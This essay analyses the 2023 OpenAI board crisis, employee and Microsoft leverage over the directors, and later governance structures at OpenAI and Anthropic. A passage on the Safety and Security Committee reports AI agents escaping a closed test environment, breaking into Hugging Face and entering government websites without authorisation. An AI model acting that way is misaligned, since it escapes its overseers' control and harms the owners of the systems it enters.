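The directors also seem to have wavered. In the texts, Altman complained that they had been saying "all weekend" that they wanted him back, and that they had asked him as recently as Saturday morning. This roughly matches his account at Davos of the directors' telephone call. Altman is the source for both accounts, though Murati did not contradict him in her replies. If he was right, the directors spent the weekend discussing the return of a man they had just called impossible to supervise, and employees who knew of those talks had good reason to think that more pressure would succeed.

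### The talks with Anthropic

On Sunday evening Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, and added, "that's what team thinks". Murati answered that the directors just did not want his hand on AGI.

The staff's suspicion had some basis. Sutskever testified that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger after the dismissal and that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about it, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger, which did not happen, could have made Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which he and his sister Daniela had left in 2020.

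The idea had some appeal for the directors. Amodei knew OpenAI's research from the inside, already ran a lab, and seemed unlikely to want Altman back. OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Nobody claimed that Anthropic was that close in November 2023, but the clause shows that OpenAI's founders had been willing to consider cooperating with a competitor.

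A merger, however, seems unlikely to have kept OpenAI's staff. Many of them had spent nearly three years competing with Anthropic. A sudden announcement that Anthropic's chief executive would manage them would have seemed to confirm their worst theory about the dismissal, especially as the directors had still not given them another explanation. The talks also suggest that the directors had not decided who would run OpenAI if Murati did not.

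### Murati's change of side

Murati is the hardest person to fit into the execution argument, because the board needed her more than anyone else and few people knew more about its case. On 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him directly. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes her warning that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She also asked Altman to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. By some accounts, she later passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who used it in a 52-page memo to the board. Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

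Murati has described a smaller role for herself. The New York Times reported that she had complained to the board about Altman before his removal, which she denied (Fortune, 2024). In her deposition, she said that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she was soon working to reverse Altman's firing. On Saturday morning she texted Nadella to coordinate how they should talk to Altman. On Sunday she and Altman exchanged 78 messages over about 14 hours. When he asked how her meeting with the directors was going, she replied "Directionally very bad". She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and wanted to replace her with a new chief executive that night. He asked whether she could turn it around. "Have been trying," she wrote, and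 she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". That same evening she told Nadella that she was "not putting my name on this", which Field takes to refer to the board's second statement. Later Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

Shortly before midnight Murati told Altman that she supported a proposal of his. He replied that the staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". He probably did not invent the idea that night, because he had asked her hours earlier whether the team should send its letter to the board, but the messages show that he was among the people urging the petition on. By the early hours of Monday Murati, who called it "our petition", was checking with Nadella a sentence in it about jobs at Microsoft. Soon afterwards she told Scott that it had nearly 500 signatures and that the board was close to resigning.

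Toner testified, with some bitterness, that Murati had told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought that legitimising it was largely up to Murati, who, she said, "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". She also called Murati "remarkably passive" and said that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal.

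Toner's description of Murati as passive doesn't fit the texts, at least by Sunday. Murati coordinated with Microsoft's chief executive, rehired the man the board had dismissed and helped to organise a petition against the board, so she had plainly sided against the directors. The description may fit Friday better, when a few words from her to the staff could have helped the directors a great deal.

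Murati gave her own explanation at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. She said that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement, and that protecting the mission and the team had made each choice clear to her at the time, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, reports that she said she acted quickly once she realised the directors' decision might be catastrophic for the company. She had already testified in court that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Tech Economy (2026).

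Her fear was reasonable, but bringing Altman back may not have been the only way to save the company. By Monday the danger of collapse came largely from the employees' threat to leave, which she was helping to organise. In her defence, rivals were already trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. That morning she asked Nadella to show support publicly so that the company would not lose people to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk). She may have believed that a united threat to leave for Microsoft was the best way to keep the staff together.

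Murati's view of Altman is fairly coherent, although Field thinks the documents mostly confuse her story, and they do make her look inconsistent about how much she contributed to the board's case. She thought he managed badly and sometimes deceived people, and she wanted him to manage better. In 2022 she proposed that he get his information from her, not that he leave. The directors heard her complaints and seem to have assumed that she would support the conclusion they drew from them, but complaining about Altman did not mean she had agreed to run the company without him.

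### Which mistakes could have changed the result

Publishing evidence would have helped with the staff, but Murati's and Sutskever's reversals suggest that ignorance of the facts was not the only problem. Sutskever had compiled the memos, and Murati had heard the directors' reasons in person. They knew the case against Altman as well as anyone at the company, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. A defender of the execution argument could reply that they changed sides because they feared everyone else would leave, and that everyone else was angry because the board had explained nothing. On this view, a public explanation on Friday might have worked even though a private one on Sunday did not. That seems possible, but only if a report about candour could have persuaded hundreds of people who admired Altman.

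The correction most likely to have changed the outcome was to secure a successor who agreed with the board. A call to Microsoft might have softened Nadella, and a communications plan would have spared the directors some of the worst rumours, but neither would have given OpenAI a leader whom the staff would follow. Nadella publicly committed himself to Murati on the Friday of the firing. If she had told the employees that afternoon that she had shared some of the board's worries, supported its decision and intended to stay, the petition would have lacked its first signature, and Sutskever might not have backed down.

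The directors had to tell her about the dismissal before they announced it, so they could have asked her then whether she would defend it in public, with little added risk to their secrecy. They could have made the announcement only if she said yes. But she testified that she still wanted Altman as chief executive, so an honest answer would probably have been no. Better execution could have revealed her opinion to the directors in time, but it could not have made her agree with them.

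The directors would then have had to find somebody else or wait. Some forum writers thought the directors should not have started by firing Altman. They could have opened an investigation, put their concerns to him in writing, compared his answers with the facts and set conditions for him to stay. Each step would have created a record for the staff and Microsoft to read. Murati said in 2026 that she should have pushed harder for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency, which is close to what the board's critics had been asking for since 2023.

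Waiting was also risky. The four directors had a majority only because three seats were empty. If Toner was right that Altman was already trying to remove her, an open investigation would have given him a reason and the time to do it. Without her, one new director siding with Altman or one director changing sides would have ended the majority. The directors may have hurried because they thought they would not get another chance.

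The execution argument is therefore strong on its third premise and much weaker on its fourth. The directors made serious mistakes, most of which they could have avoided while still keeping their plans secret. But their most important mistake was choosing Murati, and correcting it would have required a willing successor whom the staff respected nearly as much as they respected Altman. Murati called Emmett Shear, the outsider the directors turned to on Sunday, "rando twitch guy" before he had started. Even a willing, respected successor would have had to persuade the employees to stay while Microsoft was offering to hire them all.

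## The case that the board never had the power it seemed to have

Some people think that no successor could have kept OpenAI's staff and that the directors would have lost however well they prepared. On this view, the directors wrongly assumed that their legal right to dismiss Altman gave them control over the people and computers that made OpenAI valuable.

### Formal authority and effective control

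At most companies, the people with formal authority (the legal right to make a decision) also have effective control (the ability to make it hold). If a charity owns a cement works and its trustees dismiss the manager, a few deputies may leave with him, but the trustees still have the quarry and the kilns and can hire someone else to run them. Charitable ownership is not in itself the problem. Nonprofit foundations own many companies in Denmark, and *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that such companies generally perform about as well as ordinary ones and are often more stable.

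OpenAI's value lay in its trained models, the several hundred employees who knew how to build better ones, and a large amount of computing power. The directors controlled the models through the nonprofit's subsidiaries. But the employees could resign whenever they liked, and the computing power came from Microsoft, then OpenAI's only supplier.

The legal structure protected the directors mainly against shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that the directors chose their own successors, and that no shareholder could vote them out or sue them for breach of duty. On the Monday of the crisis, someone at a venture fund that had invested in OpenAI did talk of legal action, according to The Irish Times, without saying what form it would take. But the directors gave way to a threat of mass resignation by employees, whom no corporate charter can forbid to quit.

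### From a financial motive to certain defeat

The argument for a premise error is that a board can enforce a mission against a chief executive only if it can dismiss him and still have a working organisation. OpenAI's staff could deny the directors that by leaving, Microsoft by hiring the staff or cutting off OpenAI's computing power, and other investors by withholding money. Each had a financial reason to resist a dismissal that damaged the business. So, on this view, no dismissal for the sake of the mission could have held.

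Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, reached much the same conclusion eleven days after the dismissal. They argued that companies struggle to resist commercial pressure in the long run, and that AI companies cannot credibly commit to moving slowly. They assumed that the directors had dismissed Altman for being too reckless, which the directors' later testimony contradicts. This mistake does little to weaken their argument and may even strengthen it. Dishonesty is a conventional reason to dismiss a chief executive, and acting on it does not require the staff to give up any income. If a dismissal for dishonesty collapsed within five days, a dismissal meant to delay profitable products would probably have met even more resistance.

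The argument has a gap, though, because people who could do something and had a financial reason to do it would not necessarily have done it. People often pass up money, and they sometimes do the profitable thing for other reasons. So it matters how much each group had at stake and what it actually did.

### The employee share sale

When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to receive a great deal of cash. Outside investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy some of their stakes at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages and could close as soon as December, but was now in doubt. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) confirms that this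 report came out on the Saturday, so employees could read it the day after the dismissal.

The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to The Information. If the roughly 770 employees had sold the whole billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. Some of the money might have gone to other holders, though, and long-serving employees would have received far more than recent recruits. The price had also risen very fast. The Information reported that a previous sale, completed after talks that began in the autumn of 2022, had valued OpenAI at only about $27 billion.

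OpenAI's employees held rights to a share of its future profits, although most people called these rights stock. This made their position more fragile than that of ordinary shareholders. Shareholders in a failed manufacturer may recover something when the liquidators sell the machines, but a right to the future profits of a company with no staff is worth almost nothing.

The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) confirms that it closed by mid-February 2024, later than planned, at the original valuation. Nobody has shown that Thrive would have withdrawn if Murati or Shear had stayed in charge. But employees had to decide on the Monday without knowing whether it would, and even a moderate risk of losing a million dollars is alarming.

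Thrive's power over the directors was indirect. It could make employees poorer by not buying their stakes, but this alone would not have closed OpenAI, which had a popular product and Microsoft's backing. The claim that each group could have left the directors without a working organisation is therefore too strong. The other investors could probably have done so only by giving the staff a reason to leave.

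### Microsoft's money, licence and computers

Microsoft was far more powerful. It had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and Lostri and colleagues note that much of this took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI could not use those credits with another supplier. Under the same agreements, Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and received what Nadella called an exclusive licence to its technology, although OpenAI could also sell products based on it, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. So in November 2023 Microsoft had the computers and the right to use the technology, and it could continue most of OpenAI's work without OpenAI if it also hired the staff.

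Microsoft also had some formal authority. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gave the company's outside investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. Their votes depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft's share was 85 per cent. The directors could dismiss Altman without anybody's consent, but if these terms still applied in 2023, they might well have needed Microsoft's consent for the merger with Anthropic that they discussed that weekend. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified that the company had never rejected a request for approval. That is weak reassurance, because people seldom ask for something they expect a partner to refuse.

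Musk's lawyers argued that these rights gave Microsoft effective control over OpenAI's later conversion into a more conventional business. The trial did not settle the question. According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claim against Microsoft along with the rest.

Under the terms in force until 2025, the board had one large contractual power: it could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which GeekWire reports would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But hardly anyone believed in November 2023 that OpenAI had built AGI. A declaration made only to win a dispute would probably have ended in court, and it would not have persuaded employees to stay.

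Microsoft had a financial motive. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Nadella testified that Microsoft had outsourced much of its core AI development and taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" (GeekWire). This gave him a strong reason to keep OpenAI's researchers together and working on Microsoft's computers, but not necessarily to want Altman in charge of them. His public support for Murati on the Friday fits this reading. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied under oath having demanded Altman's reinstatement, which also fits. If the staff had accepted Murati, Microsoft probably would have too.

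### The job offer

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Atkins puts the cost at up to $29 billion. Either sum is about twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over the previous four years.

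Nadella said this was not the outcome he preferred. He feared that employees would leave together, and he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. His fear was sensible, and a supplier in his position had every right to make the offer, but the offer badly weakened the directors. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

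Microsoft also had a say in who would replace the directors. In messages with Altman, Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined the board. He pointed out in court that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it (GeekWire). Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Still, while the old directors were filling seats on a charity's board, a company that expected $92 billion from the charity's subsidiary was screening the candidates. Nadella testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

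### One employee's decision

A hypothetical employee has a stake worth $1 million if the share sale goes through and nothing if it fails. She gives the sale a 90 per cent chance if Altman returns. If the directors hold out, she gives it a 60 per cent chance when few colleagues have signed the letter, because most of the staff will probably stay, and a 10 per cent chance when nearly everyone has signed. Altman's return is therefore worth $300,000 to her when few have signed and $800,000 when nearly everyone has.

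But one signature among hundreds hardly affects whether he returns. If hers raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth only $300 or $800 to her. She also has to consider which side will win, because the directors could see if she signed a letter calling them incapable, and Altman could see if she didn't. Suppose that ending up on the losing side would cost her $50,000 in lost pay and promotion.

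| | Few have signed | Nearly everyone has signed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Altman returns | 20% | 90% |
| Gain from her signature through the share sale | $300 | $800 |
| Expected cost of signing, in case the directors win | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of not signing, in case Altman wins | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Net result of signing | loses $29,700 | gains $40,800 |

Signing the letter goes from a bad bet for an employee to a good one as the number of signers grows from a few of her colleagues to nearly all of them. Very little of that change comes directly from her own shares. The share sale matters mainly because it gives hundreds of people a reason to want the same result, so each can expect the others to sign.

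With these numbers, she no longer gains from signing once she thinks Altman's chance of returning is a little under 50 per cent. The directors could have lowered her estimate by refusing to negotiate, but by Altman's account they spent the weekend discussing his return. A public promise from Thrive to buy at the agreed price, whoever ran OpenAI, would have helped the directors most on the Friday, when it might have kept many people from signing the letter. Once nearly everyone had signed, the promise would have reduced the benefit of signing by only $800.

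Microsoft's offer has a much larger effect. If an employee can move to Microsoft on the same terms, she loses almost nothing when the directors win, and she gains about $10,000 by signing even when few others have signed. We would expect this if Toner was right about the offer.

### Money, loyalty and fear

The example assumes that employees cared about money and their careers, and some evidence suggests that many did. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the great majority preferred to work at a conventional startup, partly because its commercial prospects made their equity worth millions. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider, says employees did not want to move to Microsoft because they thought it slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money.

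If so, the threat was partly a bluff, and a firmer board might have called it. TechTarget's *Altman to return after OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus* reports that analysts disagreed at the time about whether the staff would really have quit. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that the directors were at first willing to test the threat. But even if most of the signatories were bluffing, OpenAI might still have been crippled by losing a few dozen senior researchers, who would have been very hard to replace. Jakub Pachocki, its head of research, had already resigned on the Friday night.

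Loyalty to Altman also mattered. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. According to GeekWire, they sent these messages around Friday night, before Microsoft had its subsidiary ready, so they apparently did not need a guarantee of equal pay to threaten to leave. Others were angry that the directors would not explain themselves, and a frank statement might have satisfied some of them.

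Sutskever gave another reason for signing, testifying that he did it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). In an earlier deposition, he said he had not been worried about losing his equity. His denial is fairly believable because he had voted to dismiss Altman when that equity was already at risk, though people who own a large stake in a company have an obvious reason to deny that it influenced them. A researcher who owned no shares might have signed for the same reason as Sutskever if she thought OpenAI was the best place to build AGI safely.

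A few people resisted signing the letter, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. He also said there had been pressure to sign. One forum writer noticed that when about 90 per cent of the staff had signed, only five of the ten researchers who wrote an OpenAI paper on interpreting AI models had done so, and one of the ten had already left. This is a tiny group, and some of them may have signed later, but if researchers with similar equity were less willing to sign, money cannot have been the only factor.

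The objection that employees had mixed motives only partly weakens the argument, because a company loses its engineers whether they leave out of loyalty or for money. But it does weaken the claim that no dismissal made for the sake of the mission could ever have lasted. Staff might accept the dismissal of a much less popular chief executive even if they all owned valuable shares.

### What the directors still won

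The settlement counts against the view that the directors had no real power. The employees' letter called on every director to resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman had to accept an investigation into his conduct and, for a few months, the loss of his board seat. He disliked the terms, writing to Microsoft's leaders on the Tuesday, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asking whether they could accept the proposed board.

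The directors could extract these concessions because they were still the only people who could legally appoint their successors. If they had refused to act, Altman could have rebuilt the team at Microsoft, but he could not have returned to OpenAI. Their formal authority gave them considerable leverage in the negotiation, though not enough to keep Altman out.

It is unclear how much the concessions achieved. Altman was back on the board by March 2024, and the published summary of the investigation did not answer the accusation against him. In the 2025 post *OpenAI #12*, thezvi concluded that Altman now effectively controlled OpenAI and that his claim that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. This may be right, but it does not prove that the directors had no power to begin with, since they could have given away too much in the settlement.

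### Whether a different board could have held

A larger board might have been harder to defeat. If seven directors with long business experience had dismissed Altman, employees would have found it harder to blame a small faction, and one director's change of mind would have mattered less. But the most realistic larger board would probably never have dismissed him. thezvi counts five directors loyal to Altman on the earlier board of nine, not including Sutskever. The dismissal passed because seats were empty, and those vacancies also made the board look weak once the staff revolted.

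Better information is a more promising remedy. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo from Murati. He alleged in the memo that Altman had lied to her about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of a safety review, but he never asked Kwon. He also repeated, without checking it, a story Murati had heard from another executive about Altman's departure from Y Combinator. He said in 2025 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. If the directors had interviewed these colleagues themselves, they would have depended less on Murati's willingness to defend the case.

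Even so, information works only on people who are open to persuasion. It could have calmed employees who were angry at the board's silence, and it might have satisfied Nadella, who complained that he could not get a clear answer. It would have done much less for an employee who mainly worried about whether Thrive would still buy her shares.

### Whether closing OpenAI would have served the mission

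The argument so far assumes that the directors needed a working company. Toner questioned this during the crisis. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly.

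Her reasoning deserves more respect than the employees gave it. A charity that runs a ferry to an island should stop the service if it discovers that the ferry is likely to sink, even if the crew lose their jobs and the island loses its only link to the mainland. Similarly, if OpenAI under Altman was more likely to harm humanity than to help it, losing the staff would have been regrettable but still a success. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be right, although for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

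The directors had not shown that the danger was extreme. They had accused their chief executive of dishonesty, which is a good reason to replace him but not obviously a reason to let the whole company fail. Even if the danger had been extreme, the company's collapse would not have ended its work. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so much the same people would have continued on Microsoft's computers, under a licence that Microsoft already held, and no nonprofit board would have had authority over them. Lostri and colleagues warned in 2023 that the dismissal could move Altman to a company where he would face fewer checks.

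This is probably why the offer changed Toner's calculation. Before it, the directors could at least hope that the staff would scatter and OpenAI's progress would slow, though even then the benefit was doubtful because some people would have gone to other labs. After the offer, a board that cared only about humanity had a good reason to prefer Altman at OpenAI with a few concessions over Altman at Microsoft with none. The directors may simply have realized that destroying the company would no longer achieve anything, though thezvi sees the outcome as a contest of nerve in which Altman was willing to destroy it and they were not.

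### How to tell the two explanations apart

The most useful records are private. OpenAI may know when each employee signed and how much equity they held. If the people with the most to gain from the share sale signed first, that would support the financial explanation, though long-serving employees also knew Altman best. If most signatures came after a board meeting or statement that failed to explain the dismissal, the directors' conduct would look more important. Thrive's internal messages could show whether it would have bought shares with Murati or Shear in charge. We can learn much less from the final count of signatures, because almost everyone signed and had several reasons to.

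A comparison with another lab would be better still. If a board gave clear evidence for dismissing its chief executive and had a respected successor ready, but still lost to employees with valuable shares and a rival job offer, that would strongly support the premise-error explanation, whereas a win for the board would strongly support the execution argument. No leading AI lab has yet provided such a case.

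The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly true. The directors' silence made employees angry and suspicious, and the share sale and Microsoft's offer meant that employees could lose money by staying quiet and risked little by threatening to leave. If the board had explained the firing clearly on the Friday, the revolt might have stayed small enough for Nadella to keep supporting Murati. That might equally have failed, since Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, and Murati, who had supplied most of its screenshots, both changed sides anyway. Waiting for the share sale to close would have removed one immediate fear, but most employees would still have had plenty to lose after a sale of about $1 billion at an $86 billion valuation.

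The evidence does not show that every attempt to dismiss a chief executive on mission grounds would fail. A board might well succeed against a less popular chief executive, or at a lab with several suppliers of computing power and a successor the staff already trust. But it would need the consent of people who have no legal duty to the mission, and OpenAI's directors had not secured that consent before they voted.

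## Boards and trusts redesigned after the crisis

While OpenAI's directors were losing their fight in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients were asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them all that it couldn't. They feared that a board might suddenly dismiss a successful chief executive. A company can ease that fear simply by making its board weaker, but many in the AI safety community had the opposite fear, that a board might need to dismiss a chief executive and fail.

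Since the crisis, OpenAI has rebuilt its board, and Anthropic has revised a trust that it already had in 2023. An internal check might withstand the kind of pressure from staff and partners that defeated OpenAI's directors if it were used for something smaller than a dismissal, such as delaying one product, because fewer people would have a reason to resist. Backing from a court or a public official might also help. OpenAI's design has some of both features, while Anthropic's depends mostly on who chooses the directors.

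### OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Outside campaigners had also pressed for this.

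In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

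The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N, and not through its 26 per cent stake. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the holder of those shares has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Both the memorandum and Delaware's terms use "sole" only for appointments, so somebody else may also be able to remove directors. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

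On paper, this is close to the power the directors had in 2023, with an extra step. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it could appoint PBC directors who would dismiss the old one. In practice, it would first have to replace its own members, because the two boards are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, found in September 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition's letters, had pointed out the same overlap when the deal was announced, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, though even two such directors would be a small minority. OpenAI had not named a second by September, but it has since put the alignment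 researcher Paul Christiano on the nonprofit's board.

Some critics of the Foundation say it has too much power, and others say it has too little. Fried told Fortune (2026) that its directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He did not expect the present directors to do anything drastic, but he worried about less congenial successors and cited Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fell out with the company's corporate owner. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. These criticisms are compatible, since Fried was describing what the directors are allowed to do and Weissman was describing what they had done.

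### The Safety and Security Committee

The most promising part of the new design is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the memorandum, it oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation and the PBC also committed to sign a contract giving the SSC an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security.

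Staff can accept a halted release much more easily than the dismissal of their chief executive. If a product is two months late, they still have their leader, their colleagues and most of the value of their shares, so few would move to another company over it. The SSC can also act on a worry about one model without proving that the chief executive is dishonest.

The memorandum also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never said how it interprets "safety and security". If a chief executive launched a product without telling the board, as Toner says Altman did with ChatGPT, he could argue that this was an ordinary business matter.

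The SSC's chair must not sit on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, holds the position. He may attend all the PBC's board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they are sent about safety. This is an improvement, but it only partly answers Toner's complaint about being kept uninformed, because Kolter won't receive anything the chief executive withholds from all of the PBC's directors.

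California can enforce these terms in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. This notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The 2023 board had no comparable agreement to rely on. Even with this agreement, a court could order OpenAI to respect the SSC's powers but could not make the SSC use them.

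### How the SSC has used its powers

Kolter described the SSC's work under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays "many other times", and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. His testimony counts against Weissman's objection, which Weissman made before the committee had operated for long under the new structure. But Kolter did not say which models the SSC delayed or for how long, and a company will readily accept a delay that barely affects its business.

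The events of that summer were a harder test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

The harm came from models in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The SSC's remit also covers development, and it might have been able to order the test stopped, but only if it had known that something was wrong. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation.

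OpenAI then paused or delayed work on its models several times within a few weeks. In August it paused some training and testing because its Astra model was approaching what the company calls a critical level of cyber capability. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance its greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

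The SSC exists to make decisions like these, but the public explanation for the delay came from an executive and credited OpenAI's researchers. It is not publicly known whether the SSC demanded any of these steps, approved them or only heard about them afterwards. If managers acted alone, that reflects well on their conduct in September 2026, but it does not show whether the committee could stop managers who wanted to go ahead.

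The SSC also appears understaffed. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

That role gives the Foundation a financial reason to hesitate before halting a model. By September 2026 its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the $1 billion minimum it had promised to spend in a year. The rule about motives forbids SSC members to consider this loss. They may find that difficult if they see using the money to cure diseases as part of the mission.

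### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a PBC, relies on an outside trust to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Former trustees include Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity with close ties to the AI safety community. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors.

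Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 made it clearer how many directors its trust really controls. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Stockholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four directors, but in a dispute with the founders it can count on only three votes.

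Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, which can deny the trust a working majority. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's formal majority has therefore let Anthropic give an executive a seat on the committee.

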